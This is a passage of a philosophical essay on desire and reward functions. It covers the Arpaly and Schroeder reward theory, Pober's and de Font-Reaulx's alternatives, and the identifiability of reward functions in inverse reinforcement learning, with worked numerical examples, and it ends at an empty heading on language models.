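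On some theories, to desire cheese is for cheese to seem good or worth pursuing. These theories can do without a reward function, but they make animals harder to understand. A rat seems to want to get away from a cat, but it is doubtful that a rat represents anything as good. And if cheese seems good to one animal and grapes to another, some further fact has to explain the difference.

### Desire as part of a learning system

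The remaining theory defines desire in terms of reward. Fred Dretske proposed in 1988 that an animal's desires determine which outcomes will drive its learning. Schroeder developed the idea into a full theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and then with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They hold that to desire something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward, which means that representing it drives the kind of learning modeled in reinforcement learning.

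Arpaly and Schroeder reach this theory by treating desire as a natural kind, much as chemists treat water. They begin with the familiar effects of desire on action, feeling and thought, and look for whatever in the brain produces them. Schroeder thinks a single system produces them, made up of the dopamine system of the midbrain and the structures it connects to. On this view, the effects on action and feeling are ordinary consequences of desire, not part of what desire is. Arpaly and Schroeder say that desires commonly cause impulses to act, but only "contingently".

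Pober describes the mechanism as essentially temporal-difference learning, with one stream of activity for the reward the animal is receiving and another for the reward it expects. The learning signal comes from comparing the two.

Arpaly and Schroeder illustrate this with Juan, a beginner dancing with an experienced partner. The partner moves towards him, he steps back at the right moment, and the partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, he will be more likely to time the step well next time, and the theory implies that in some sense he wanted the smile. He probably wanted it as an instance of something else that he desires for its own sake, such as his partner's approval.

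A person who wants approval still wants it while asleep, so the desire cannot be the learning signal itself. Schroeder identifies the desire with a lasting feature of how the brain is organised, because of which a representation of approval would contribute to a learning signal if the representation occurred. Pober compares the desire to a light bulb connected to a switch, and the learning signal to the light the bulb gives off when switched on.

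This lets the reward theory determine whether the animal in the maze wanted the cheese or the reward of 10, which the learning rule did not determine. Schroeder identifies what the animal wants by the representation that produces the 10. If it is a representation of cheese, the animal wants cheese, but if it is a representation of saltiness, the animal wants something salty, and a salted cracker would do just as well.

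The theory defines the animal's basic desires in terms of the reward function but doesn't explain the reward function itself. Asking why the rewards are (10, 0) is the same as asking why the animal wants cheese for its own sake. Schroeder does allow the system to create further desires through learning, as Sripada does in his football fan example.

### The case against the action theory

Arpaly and Schroeder can agree with Quinn about Radioman. Radioman is disposed to turn on radios, but nothing in the description implies that a radio coming on drives any learning in him, so he need not desire it. Schroeder also argues that desires can't be distinguished from habits and intentions by their role in causing action, because all three cause actions.

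Another advantage of Schroeder's theory is how it handles the strength of desires. A father's readiness to act for his daughter's welfare varies with his mood and sleepiness, but he doesn't seem to want her welfare less when he is tired. If his desire were a disposition to act, it should weaken along with the disposition. Schroeder instead treats desire as a state that normally causes such dispositions, so it can stay the same while other things interfere with its effects. This seems to me merely to restate that dispositions can be blocked, which a careful action theorist also accepts, but Schroeder can at least point to something in the brain when he says that the desire has not changed.

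Pober mentions a variation on Radioman that is a problem for both theories. In it, Radioman's brain does produce a learning signal whenever a radio comes on, but he still feels no pleasure and sees no point in it. The reward theory now implies that he wants radios to be on. Anyone who agreed with Quinn because Radioman's behaviour made no sense to Radioman himself has the same reason to reject this implication.

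### Objections to the reward theory

Leonard Katz (2005), reviewing Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks that Schroeder relies on two meanings of "reward". In psychology, a reward is whatever strengthens the behaviour that led to it, whether or not anyone notices, whereas in ordinary speech it is something people want and receive for what they have done. If learning theory is about rewards in the psychologist's sense, and getting what one desires is a reward in the ordinary sense, it doesn't follow that learning theory explains what desire is.

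Arpaly and Schroeder's later argument doesn't need the word "reward". They start from the causes of wanting behaviour and use neuroscience to trace them to the dopamine system. But their theory depends heavily on what this system does. Katz points out that dopamine signals respond to unexpected rewards, newly predicted rewards, novelty and uncertainty, and that about 14% of the relevant neurons fire in response to unpleasant events. Pober reports that researchers have since questioned whether these circuits compute reward at all, although he thinks the idea that the brain computes prediction errors is secure.

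Katz's other main objection is to Schroeder's account of hunger. Schroeder counts only stable states as basic desires, and the desire for food comes and goes, so he concludes that people want food only as a means to keeping quantities such as blood sugar near their set points. Katz finds it hard to believe that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants nothing but this as an end in itself. Katz seems right, and Schroeder could probably give up the conclusion. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a meal is more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one, but a representation of the meal could still produce the reward. Eating would then be a basic desire whose strength varied with the body's needs.

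Pober accepts most of the theory but thinks it identifies desire with the wrong half of the system. He imagines two people, Marge and Homer. Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet.

| Case | Reward expected | Reward received | Desire on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory | Desire on Pober's theory |
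|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marge, before her first frog legs | None | High | Yes | No |
| Homer, unwrapping the bar | High | None | No | Yes |
| Maze animal, before its first taste of cheese | 0 | 10 | Yes | No |

Arpaly and Schroeder can explain these cases by redescribing the desires. Perhaps Marge always wanted food that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Perhaps Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed the bar would still provide it. Pober admits this is possible, but it is simpler to say that Homer wanted the Milky Way and that Marge acquired a new desire.

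Pober's main argument is about timing. In an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys learned to press a lever for apple juice when a light blinked. At first their dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons fired at the light instead, because the juice was no longer a surprise. A desire for juice can make a monkey press the lever only if it is active before the juice arrives. Activity in response to received reward comes too late, so Pober concludes that desires are states of the part of the system that expects reward.

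One could reply on Arpaly and Schroeder's behalf that the monkey expects juice to be rewarding only because juice has rewarded it before, so what it finds rewarding is still a cause of its action, though an earlier one. Arpaly and Schroeder themselves reject Pober's view because an expectation of reward is a prediction, which can be true or false, while a desire cannot.

Pober answers that we should separate what a mental state represents from what we do with it. Someone can both believe and desire that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. If it turns out cloudy, she should give up the belief, but if she had a machine that controlled the weather, she should use it to satisfy the desire. A prediction of reward could likewise be a desire if the brain uses it to guide pursuit. This seems incomplete, though, because the brain also corrects its predictions of reward when they turn out wrong, and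 to that extent they behave like beliefs. If a Milky Way is less rewarding than Homer's brain predicted, the next one will tempt him less.

Arpaly and Schroeder place an animal's basic motives in its reward function, whereas Pober places them in something closer to its value function. If Pober is right, we could know all the numbers in an animal's reward function (10, 0) and still not know what it wants now, because we would also need to know what it has learned to expect.

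The choice of theory also affects how we judge people with addictions. We condemn a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine, but probably less harshly than one who does it to watch a football match. Arpaly and Schroeder explain the difference by arguing that cocaine makes the brain expect far more reward than it gets. This expectation motivates the addict more strongly than their actual desire for the drug would, and on their view people deserve blame only for what their desires reveal. They add that much addictive behaviour is habit. On Pober's theory the inflated expectation is the desire, so this excuse fails, though other excuses may still work.

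A reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews rejects the explanation for another reason. The reviewer argues that a craving is just a strong desire taking up more and more attention as it goes unsatisfied, so cravings are evidence that the addict's desire really is strong. The reviewer also doubts that habit excuses anyone, since being habitual doesn't make cruelty any better, and points out that people can often stop a tic just by noticing it, which doesn't work for addiction.

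Addicts often struggle to control themselves, and scientists usually hold that self-control depends on the prefrontal cortex. The reviewer suggests that there may be a more intellectual kind of desire, based on judgments about what would be best, which acts through the dopamine system without originating there. Without this kind of desire, the reviewer thinks, the theory becomes "a kind of psychological egoism" in which every action aims at a reward for the agent.

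It is plausible that there is a second kind of desire, but the charge of egoism is hasty. If a father's representation of his daughter's welfare drives his learning, the theory implies that he wants her to do well. The learning signal makes this a desire, but the desire is for her welfare, not for the signal.

Goldman (2017), in *What desires are, and are not*, objects more generally that the link with learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for desire. He prefers a cluster of criteria that together suffice for a clear case, although none is required. On his view, psychology can keep the concept of desire without reducing it to anything in the brain. Arpaly and Schroeder's best response is that a common cause would explain why the signs in the cluster occur together. If neuroscientists found several causes, Goldman's position would be more plausible.

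### What the reward theory implies for machines

On Schroeder's theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel could still want sunny days, as long as representations of sunshine drove its learning in the right way. Schroeder accepts this consequence, but critics such as Michael Bratman find it hard to believe. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan takes it as a reason to think that a computer program might have desires too. The program would not need a body or emotions, and we would not have to settle whether it was conscious.

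Not every program that learns from rewards would qualify. The program that mastered Go learned from its wins, but in such programs separate code usually checks who has won and sends the learner a number. The theory requires the learner's own representation of winning to drive its learning. If we count the scoring code as part of the system, as Singh and colleagues count the source of an animal's rewards as part of the animal, the system represents wins and learns from them, so it appears to want to win. This is much less clear if we count only the network that receives the number.

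The theory has a stranger implication for trained programs. It treats a desire as a standing readiness to produce learning signals, so if engineers copy a trained program without the machinery that updated it, the copy has no desires, however well it plays. Pober's version has the same result, because he also defines desires by what would trigger a learning signal. An action theorist would attribute the same desire to the copy as to the original, which seems more natural for a program that still plans many moves ahead to win. This suggests that learning may usually produce desires without being part of what a desire is. We can't determine from either definition what a particular trained system is after, because that depends on what training did to it.

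### The puzzle of reward

De Font-Reaulx thinks that theories of this kind give reward two roles that nothing in us can fill together. In the standard mathematics, the agent learns from r and also tries to maximise the total of r. For a creature with a brain, the signal it learns from has to be something simple that it can produce innately. But what the creature ultimately pursues should be able to account for everything it cares about.

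A designer can send an artificial agent a number that represents what she wants. Julia Haas, in a guide to reinforcement learning for philosophers, explains why animals don't get their rewards this way. As Juechems and Summerfield argue, the world gives an animal only sights, tastes and other sensations, with no separate reward signal, so the animal has to work out for itself how rewarding those sensations are.

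De Font-Reaulx considers two accounts of what reward is in humans. Nativists identify it with signals that a few things trigger innately, such as rich food, sex and bodily injury. Everything else, such as a $20 bill, gets its value by predicting these signals. This account fits reward's role in learning, but it implies that science and love are only means to more signals. The theory that people want only pleasure has long faced the same objection. Nativism also implies that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced the signal. But people regard similar behaviour, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem, and they can resist it when they think about it.

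The objection about the button applies only if we pursue the reward signal itself. Schroeder can avoid it because he says we desire what triggers the signal. The objection about science and love remains unless new things can become rewarding in their own right, as Schroeder and Sripada think they can.

Others identify reward with achieving one's goals, including learned ones such as proving Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers or seeing one's children flourish. This fits the idea that reward is what we pursue, but it leads to the regress about learned goals that Rigoli avoids. De Font-Reaulx adds that such goals don't drive learning as calories do. An animal can learn from the taste of sugar within a second, but a proof may take a lifetime, so it can hardly teach anyone how to act from day to day.

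### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx separates the reward signals that teach us from what we pursue, which is a hidden quantity he calls basic value. The signals are evidence about that quantity. He compares this with sight, where light on the retina leads the brain to represent an object as three metres away. The representation is about the distance, not the retina.

This would explain why people can change what they want without any new reward. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. It would also explain why a sensible agent wouldn't press the button. A signal it produced artificially would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion whose cause the agent understood.

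A similar idea has appeared independently on the forum LessWrong. David Lorell, one of its proponents there, gives the example of escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. Someone who feels disgust on tasting it might conclude that she doesn't value it. If she then learns that people have a built-in aversion to ants in the mouth, her disgust becomes weaker evidence about whether she values the dish, just as a wet pavement is weaker evidence of rain once we learn that a sprinkler was on. Another participant in the discussion asked about a sadist who would feel good hurting people but doesn't endorse it and never does it. It isn't obvious whether that feeling is misleading evidence about his values or good evidence of a value that his other values outweigh.

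De Font-Reaulx's model adds a hidden parameter θ to the usual picture. The function u_θ(s, a, s′) gives the basic value of taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. The agent doesn't know the true parameter, θ*. After each step it receives an observation o, and it has a model of how likely each observation is for each possible θ:

P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, θ)

The agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about θ, then values each state by averaging that state's value over the possible values of θ, weighted by their updated probabilities.

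Suppose an animal initially thinks cheese is equally likely to have a basic value of 10 or 0. It assumes that eating cheese gives a strong signal 80% of the time if the value is 10 and 20% of the time if it is 0.

| Strong signals so far | Probability that cheese is worth 10 | Estimated value of cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 | 80% | 8 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 9.41 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 9.85 |

If the agent's model is right and the evidence isn't systematically misleading, its estimates will approach the truth.

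A brain need not do these calculations. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning will also work, with the observation in place of the reward:

δ = oₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The main condition is that the signal is right on average for each kind of step:

E[oₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁] = u_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

If cheese is worth 10, signals of 12 and 8 do no harm in the long run because the errors cancel out. But a systematically wrong signal makes the agent's estimates wrong too. De Font-Reaulx's example is an agent for which healthy eating has basic value but whose signal responds to sugar. If cake has a basic value of 2 but gives an average signal of 10, the agent will learn to value it at 10, and eating more cake will only confirm that estimate. The proof also assumes that the agent stores a separate estimate for each state.

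In a forum comment, de Font-Reaulx describes standard temporal-difference learning as the special case in which the signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows it. A less certain agent would have a reason to avoid irreversible actions, since it might later discover that what it had been pursuing was not valuable.

### Whether basic value answers the source question

De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind. It is the quantity that motivates an agent more strongly when the agent expects more of it. This quantity need not exist outside the mind. He imagines an agent called Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We could explain everything Kurt does by his estimates of how holy things are, even if nothing is holy.

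This works as an explanation of Kurt's behaviour, but the claims about evidence seem to need more. An optical illusion can mislead us about an object's distance because the object really is at some distance. If nothing is holy and nothing else fixes the correct answer, it is unclear what it would mean for Kurt's feelings in a chapel to be right on average about its holiness. The condition for convergence compares the signal with u_θ*, so it assumes that there is a true θ*. Lorell also asks what, if anything, the values in his own version correspond to in the world. De Font-Reaulx leaves this as a further question.

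He notes a similarity to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. In that setting the person is the clear source of the hidden quantity, but an animal has no one in that role.

In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx argues that rational agents treat value as they treat weight, as something independent of them that they can estimate. But two animals that both estimate value can still differ over cheese and grapes. Cheese might give them different signals, or they might interpret the same signal differently. If the animal in the table had taken a strong signal as a sign of low value, swapping the 80% and the 20%, three strong signals would have lowered its estimate for cheese from 5 to 0.15. It can't learn from experience which interpretation to start with. De Font-Reaulx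 suggests that evolution has tuned our minds to interpret the signals in ways that steer us towards what is good for us. He may be right, but then the answer to the source question is evolution rather than basic value.

The proposal makes more progress on what a motive is. It separates the signal from the thing pursued, and it allows for an agent that is mistaken about what it wants most. But it still needs a reward function. The function u_θ assigns a number to each step of the agent's experience, and the agent tries to maximise the total, which is all the standard theory requires of a reward function. When the signals are right on average, an ordinary learner that treated them as noisy rewards would learn the same values. When they are wrong, as with the cake, a learner that relies on temporal differences alone will pursue the cake, and its behaviour won't show that its real aim was health.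 To show that, we would need other evidence of θ*, such as a tendency to want less cake after reading the label.

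## Whether behaviour can reveal the reward function

An agent that keeps eating cake may be aiming at health and misreading the evidence, or it may just want cake. Watching it eat won't tell us which, but many researchers have hoped that watching it in enough situations would. If an agent's behaviour determined its reward function, nobody would have to assume one. We could define a motive as whatever the agent's behaviour shows it to be pursuing, and we could learn the rewards of (10, 0) by observing the animal in the maze.

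Economists infer people's preferences from their purchases, a method they call revealed preference. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone watching a perfect controller could work out what it was minimising. The machine learning version, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour.

### Interpretation and charity

In philosophy, the hope is most closely associated with Daniel Dennett. We can predict what a chess computer will do from its circuits, or from what its designers built it to do. We can also treat it as if it wanted to win and had beliefs about the board, and work out what a rational player would do. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them is a useful way to predict and explain what it does, so it doesn't need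 a reward function inside it.

Behaviour depends on beliefs as well as desires. An animal that turns right may want grapes and know they are there, or it may want cheese and wrongly believe it is there. Interpreters of an unknown language face a similar problem, since they can't tell what a speaker's sentences mean without knowing what the speaker believes, and vice versa. Donald Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter has to work out both together, and he took decision theory as a model.

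Davidson's interpreter relies on a principle of charity, assuming that the speaker is mostly rational and mostly right about the world. David Lewis extended charity to desires. His interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone with the agent's history. If an animal has just watched an experimenter put the cheese on the left and then turns right, where the grapes are, charity suggests that it wants the grapes.

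Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from choices between gambles, but this does not make charity unnecessary. An animal that presses a lever reveals how it feels about a 60% chance of cheese only if it believes that the lever offers that chance. Lewis thought that an agent's choices and evidence leave its beliefs and desires underdetermined. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson go further and challenge the argument that an interpreter who knew every physical fact could work out what an agent believes and desires.

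### Many rewards for one policy

Even if we know exactly what an agent believes, and it never makes a mistake, its behaviour fits many reward functions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the full set in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The set always includes the reward function that gives 0 for everything, because every policy then earns a total of 0 and is optimal, including the one we observed.

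Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no number of experiments can exclude the zero reward. An indifferent agent may happen to act just like one with a motive, so a method that always recognised indifferent agents would misjudge some agents that have motives. One can reply that such a coincidence is unlikely. If an indifferent animal chose at random between two directions, the probability that it would turn towards the cheese ten times in a row would be less than one in a thousand.

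Ruling out rewards that fit the behaviour only by coincidence doesn't help us choose between rewards that explain it properly. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x, and passes through another square, y, when y lies on such a path. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps y offers a smaller reward worth collecting on the way.

A more stubborn ambiguity comes from a theorem that Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999, the result behind the marathon runner's harmless bonuses. Give every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and let the score be 0 wherever the task ends. Then change the reward for each step from s to s′ as follows:

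R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is called potential-based shaping, and it never changes which behaviour is best. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can go left for a reward of 1, or go right for a reward of 0 followed by a reward of 2. Going right is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent goes right. Now give the midpoint of the right-hand route a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
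|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 |
| Right, to the midpoint | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| From the midpoint to the end | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −3 |
| Total value of going right | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 4.5 + 0.9 × (−3) = 1.8 |

The agent gains reward equal to the midpoint's potential when it arrives there and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over any complete route, the added terms sum to −Φ of the starting state, so they change the total reward of every option by the same amount.

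The two reward functions suggest different motives. With the original rewards, the agent seems to want to reach the end of the route and to pass through the midpoint only to get there. With the shaped rewards, it seems to want to reach the midpoint, and reaching the end is penalized. It still moves on because it loses 0.5 for each step it waits at the midpoint, for a total of 5 if it waits forever, and loses only 3 by leaving. Schroeder would say that the two agents have different basic desires if their brains represent these events as the table describes, even though they act identically.

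Recording the agent's prediction errors might not help either. If the learner with shaped rewards starts with value estimates lower by Φ(s) in each state, the potentials cancel in the formula for δ and both learners have the same errors throughout. On the first trip from the midpoint to the end, for example, a learner with the original rewards and an estimate of 0 has an error of 2 − 0 = 2, and one with the shaped rewards and an estimate of −5 has an error of −3 + 5 = 2. To tell them apart, a neuroscientist would have to measure the reward separately from the expectation.

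### Why the ambiguity matters

If we only want to copy an agent's behaviour in the same environment, any reward function that makes this behaviour best will do. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions are consistent with different kinds of evidence, and found that the differences between these functions start to matter when the environment changes.

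Suppose an animal can press a lever that delivers cheese half the time and grapes half the time. A press is worth 5 on average if the animal's reward is 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes, 0 for cheese and 10 for grapes, or 5 for either, so an experimenter can't tell these reward functions apart from the animal's willingness to press. If the lever then delivers only grapes, a press is worth 0, 10 or 5 respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When reward can depend on where an action leads, a reward function that perfectly fits behaviour in one environment can give any average value, in a new environment, to each action whose possible results have changed.

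An agent's mistakes can reveal how much better one option is than another. If the agent always takes the better option, an observer learns only which one is better. But suppose it errs more often when less is at stake, choosing the better option 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. The observer can then calculate the difference from how often the agent errs. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons of this kind carry more information than perfect ones, provided that the noise has the assumed form.

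Even so, noise doesn't remove the ambiguity from shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied, weighted by a number λ. Such agents take every action with some probability. Suppose we know these probabilities, π(a|s), exactly. We can then assign any value v(s) we like to each state, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed policy:

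f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The last term is the discounted average value of the state that comes next. The values remain free because the policy doesn't provide enough information to determine all the rewards. For example, a maze with 10 states and four actions in each has 40 unknown rewards. The four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides only 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 undetermined, one for each state.

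### Experiments that narrow the options

An experimenter can also vary the agent's options and see when its choice changes. The earlier animal, with rewards of 10 for cheese and 8 for grapes, still chooses the cheese when it is two steps further away than the grapes, since 10 × 0.81 = 8.1. It switches to the grapes when the cheese is three steps further away, since 10 × 0.729 = 7.29. An observer who knows γ and sees where the animal switches can conclude that the grapes are worth between 73% and 81% as much as the cheese.

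Amin and Singh show how far this method could go if the experimenter could build any environment. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, to find the best and the worst, and then tests every other state against gambles between these two. In the earlier example, cheese had a utility of 10, bread 6 and grapes 0. The animal chooses bread over a gamble with a 50% chance of cheese and a 50% chance of grapes. It prefers the gamble when the chance of cheese is 75%, and again at 62.5%, but takes the bread at 56.25%. These four choices place the value of bread between 5.625 and 6.25, and each further choice halves the range. Because one environment can test many states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

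Real experimenters have less power. In simulations by Amin and Singh, the experimenter could only add walls to a 10 by 10 grid on which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best single-maze method had an error of more than 5 in its worst estimate. Choosing each new maze to eliminate as many reward functions as possible was an effective way to reduce the error.

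Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for their agents. An observer can recover a reward function up to an added constant by watching agents act on it with two different discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments. The example with the midpoint shows how a second discount rate helps. If γ falls to 0.4, going right is worth 0.8 with the original rewards, so the agent goes left. With the shaped rewards, calculated for γ = 0.9, going right is worth 4.5 − 1.2 = 3.3, so the agent still goes right.

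Changing the environment is less reliable. Cao and colleagues attach each reward to an action in a state, so the agent gets the 4.5 for going right. If the experimenter removes the midpoint so that going right leads straight out of the maze, this agent will still go right, while one with the original rewards will go left. But if the 4.5 is for reaching the midpoint, removing the midpoint removes that reward too, and both agents go left. The 1999 theorem covers every environment when rewards can depend on where a step leads, so no change to the maze could expose this kind of shaping.

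It is also hard to change how steeply an animal discounts the future. We could use a second animal with a different discount rate, but we would have to assume that both have the same reward function, which is part of what we wanted to find out.

### Agents that may be irrational

These methods all assume that the agent makes no mistakes, or makes them in a known pattern. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It divides an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy. A person's planner includes all their biases, forgetfulness and bad habits. A pair (p, R) fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, so further experiments can't add anything.

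Any reward function now fits any policy, because some planner will always produce that policy from that reward function. The animal that seeks cheese could be any of the following.

| Planner | Reward function | What the animal is like |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | 10 for cheese, 0 for grapes | It wants cheese and gets it |
| Minimises total reward | −10 for cheese, 0 for grapes | It wants to avoid cheese and always fails |
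| Ignores reward and follows π | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and has a fixed routine |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does in each state, 0 for anything else | It wants to do each thing it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does in each state, 0 for anything else | It dislikes each thing it does and does it anyway |

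Most people would reject all but the first row. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the other rows are not needlessly complicated, which rules out a natural reason for rejecting them. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the simplest pair that fits π takes 1,000 characters. Applying its planner to its reward function produces π, so a program for π needs only slightly more, perhaps 1,010. A few more characters turn that program into a planner that ignores its input and always follows π, and a reward of 0 for everything adds hardly any. The pair in the third row therefore needs about 1,020 characters, close to the minimum of 1,000. The pairs in the last two rows also need only π and a few extra instructions. The pair in the second row is the program for the first with two minus signs added.

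The proof applies to programming languages in which these operations are short. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair had the shortest program, but they would need to know the true pair first. Penalising slow programs doesn't solve the problem. Requiring only the planner or only the reward function to be simple doesn't solve it either, because each of the last three pairs has one extremely simple half.

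Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is more complex than these rivals, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A true account of a person would have to say how much of their behaviour comes from each bias. It would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. The people Slovic and Tversky asked about Allais's gambles disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. These points make the claim plausible, but the problem of the minus signs remains even if it is wrong.

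Many biases might turn out to be good strategies for a creature with limited time and memory in its ancestors' environment, so one could try to use evolution to decide which behaviour is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely difficult in practice, and would assume that people's goals roughly match evolutionary fitness. Sorg's experiments count against that assumption, since the best reward for a limited agent can differ greatly from fitness.

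Even when no observation could separate two pairs, the choice between them matters to someone trying to help the agent. A helper who accepted the first row of the table would bring the animal cheese, while one who accepted the second would hide it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay, compares such pairs with two physical theories that always make the same predictions. In the physical case, a physicist can use either theory, and nothing practical depends on which is true.

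### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to suggest one possible solution. Alice has a full house, which beats every hand Bob could hold except four tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She would do this if she wanted money and had calculated from the cards that she would probably win. She would also do it if she wanted Bob to like her, hoped to lose to him, and had concluded from his confidence that he must have the tens.

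If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. That would give us evidence about her motive that her behaviour on this hand could not. But we would have to know that a variable called "Bob's behaviour" really represents Bob's behaviour, and the variables in a brain aren't even labelled.

If Alice were a real person, we would probably watch what she did on other nights, and most of us would agree about what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what sensible behaviour looks like, and that we have not learned these from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions.

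Charity is an assumption of this kind. It rules out the animal that hates cheese and always fails to avoid it, because that animal is as irrational as possible. But assuming rationality does not rule out the animal in the fourth row, which gets the greatest possible reward at every step and so is perfectly rational by its own standard. To exclude it, an interpreter needs a view about which things an agent could sensibly want, as Lewis saw.

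### Which outcomes count as different

The fourth row works because it treats every action in every state as a separate thing to want. The philosopher John Broome examined this approach in *Weighing Goods* (1991). In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, because climbing frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly.

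Maurice's preferences seem to go in a circle, which would violate transitivity. He can reply that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone climbing, since only the second is cowardly. His preferences then cover four outcomes and don't form a circle. But anyone could make the same reply about any choices. If we may always divide outcomes more finely, no behaviour can violate transitivity, and we learn nothing about someone by discovering that their behaviour fits a utility function.

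Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice passes this test because it is reasonable to care about cowardice. An animal said to value turning left at one tile and right at the next would fail it, unless something about the tiles made them worth caring about.

This limit does what a preference for simplicity could not, but it requires a judgement about what is worth wanting. People who think that no basic preference is more rational than another can't accept it. It is also unclear how to apply it to a rat. A biologist might ask instead which differences the rat can perceive, or which have mattered to its survival. Either test would rule out many reward functions, but it would need facts about the rat's senses or ancestry as well as its behaviour. An interpreter can then define a motive without assuming a particular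 reward function, as long as they restrict which reward functions the agent might have.

### Goals for rocks and thermostats

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) turned Dennett's idea into mathematics, without claiming to capture all of it. They describe a system by how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. An observer interprets the system by imagining an environment it might believe it is in and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the system's chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

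McGregor and colleagues prove that every system passes this test, since each has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. They also prove that a goal and a set of beliefs can single out a behaviour as the only best one exactly when that behaviour involves no randomness. For any such behaviour, one can imagine an environment in which any departure from it makes success permanently impossible. A rock that lies still, for example, behaves as if it had a goal and believed that moving would put that goal out of reach forever. Random behaviour can't be singled out in this way because it is a mixture of non-random behaviours, and if the mixture is the best possible, so is each behaviour in it.

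Beliefs and goals are hard to separate even in less contrived cases. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step. It moves to room X if it succeeds and room Y if it fails, but it can't tell which room it is in. Action A brings success in X, and action B brings success in Y. If the agent only wants to succeed at least once, it should choose B, because its choice matters only if the first step failed. An observer who saw it choose B could conclude that it was sure it was in Y, when it thought X was nine times more likely.

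McGregor and colleagues regard the variety of interpretations as a strength, because Dennett presented the intentional stance as something an observer can choose to take. They accept that their theory provides no way to judge which interpretations are better. Dennett judged them by their usefulness. Attributing hopes to a rock doesn't improve our predictions about it, but assuming that an animal wants cheese lets us predict what it will do in a maze it has never seen. Some researchers have tried to use such comparisons to measure how goal-directed a system is.

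Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) draw a more radical conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°. To call this goal meaningless, we need a principle that separates meaningful goals from the rest, and they think the choice of principle is arbitrary. They are right that behaviour doesn't supply the principle, but we can still have a reason to choose one principle over another, such as that it helps us predict new behaviour.

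### Interpreting language models

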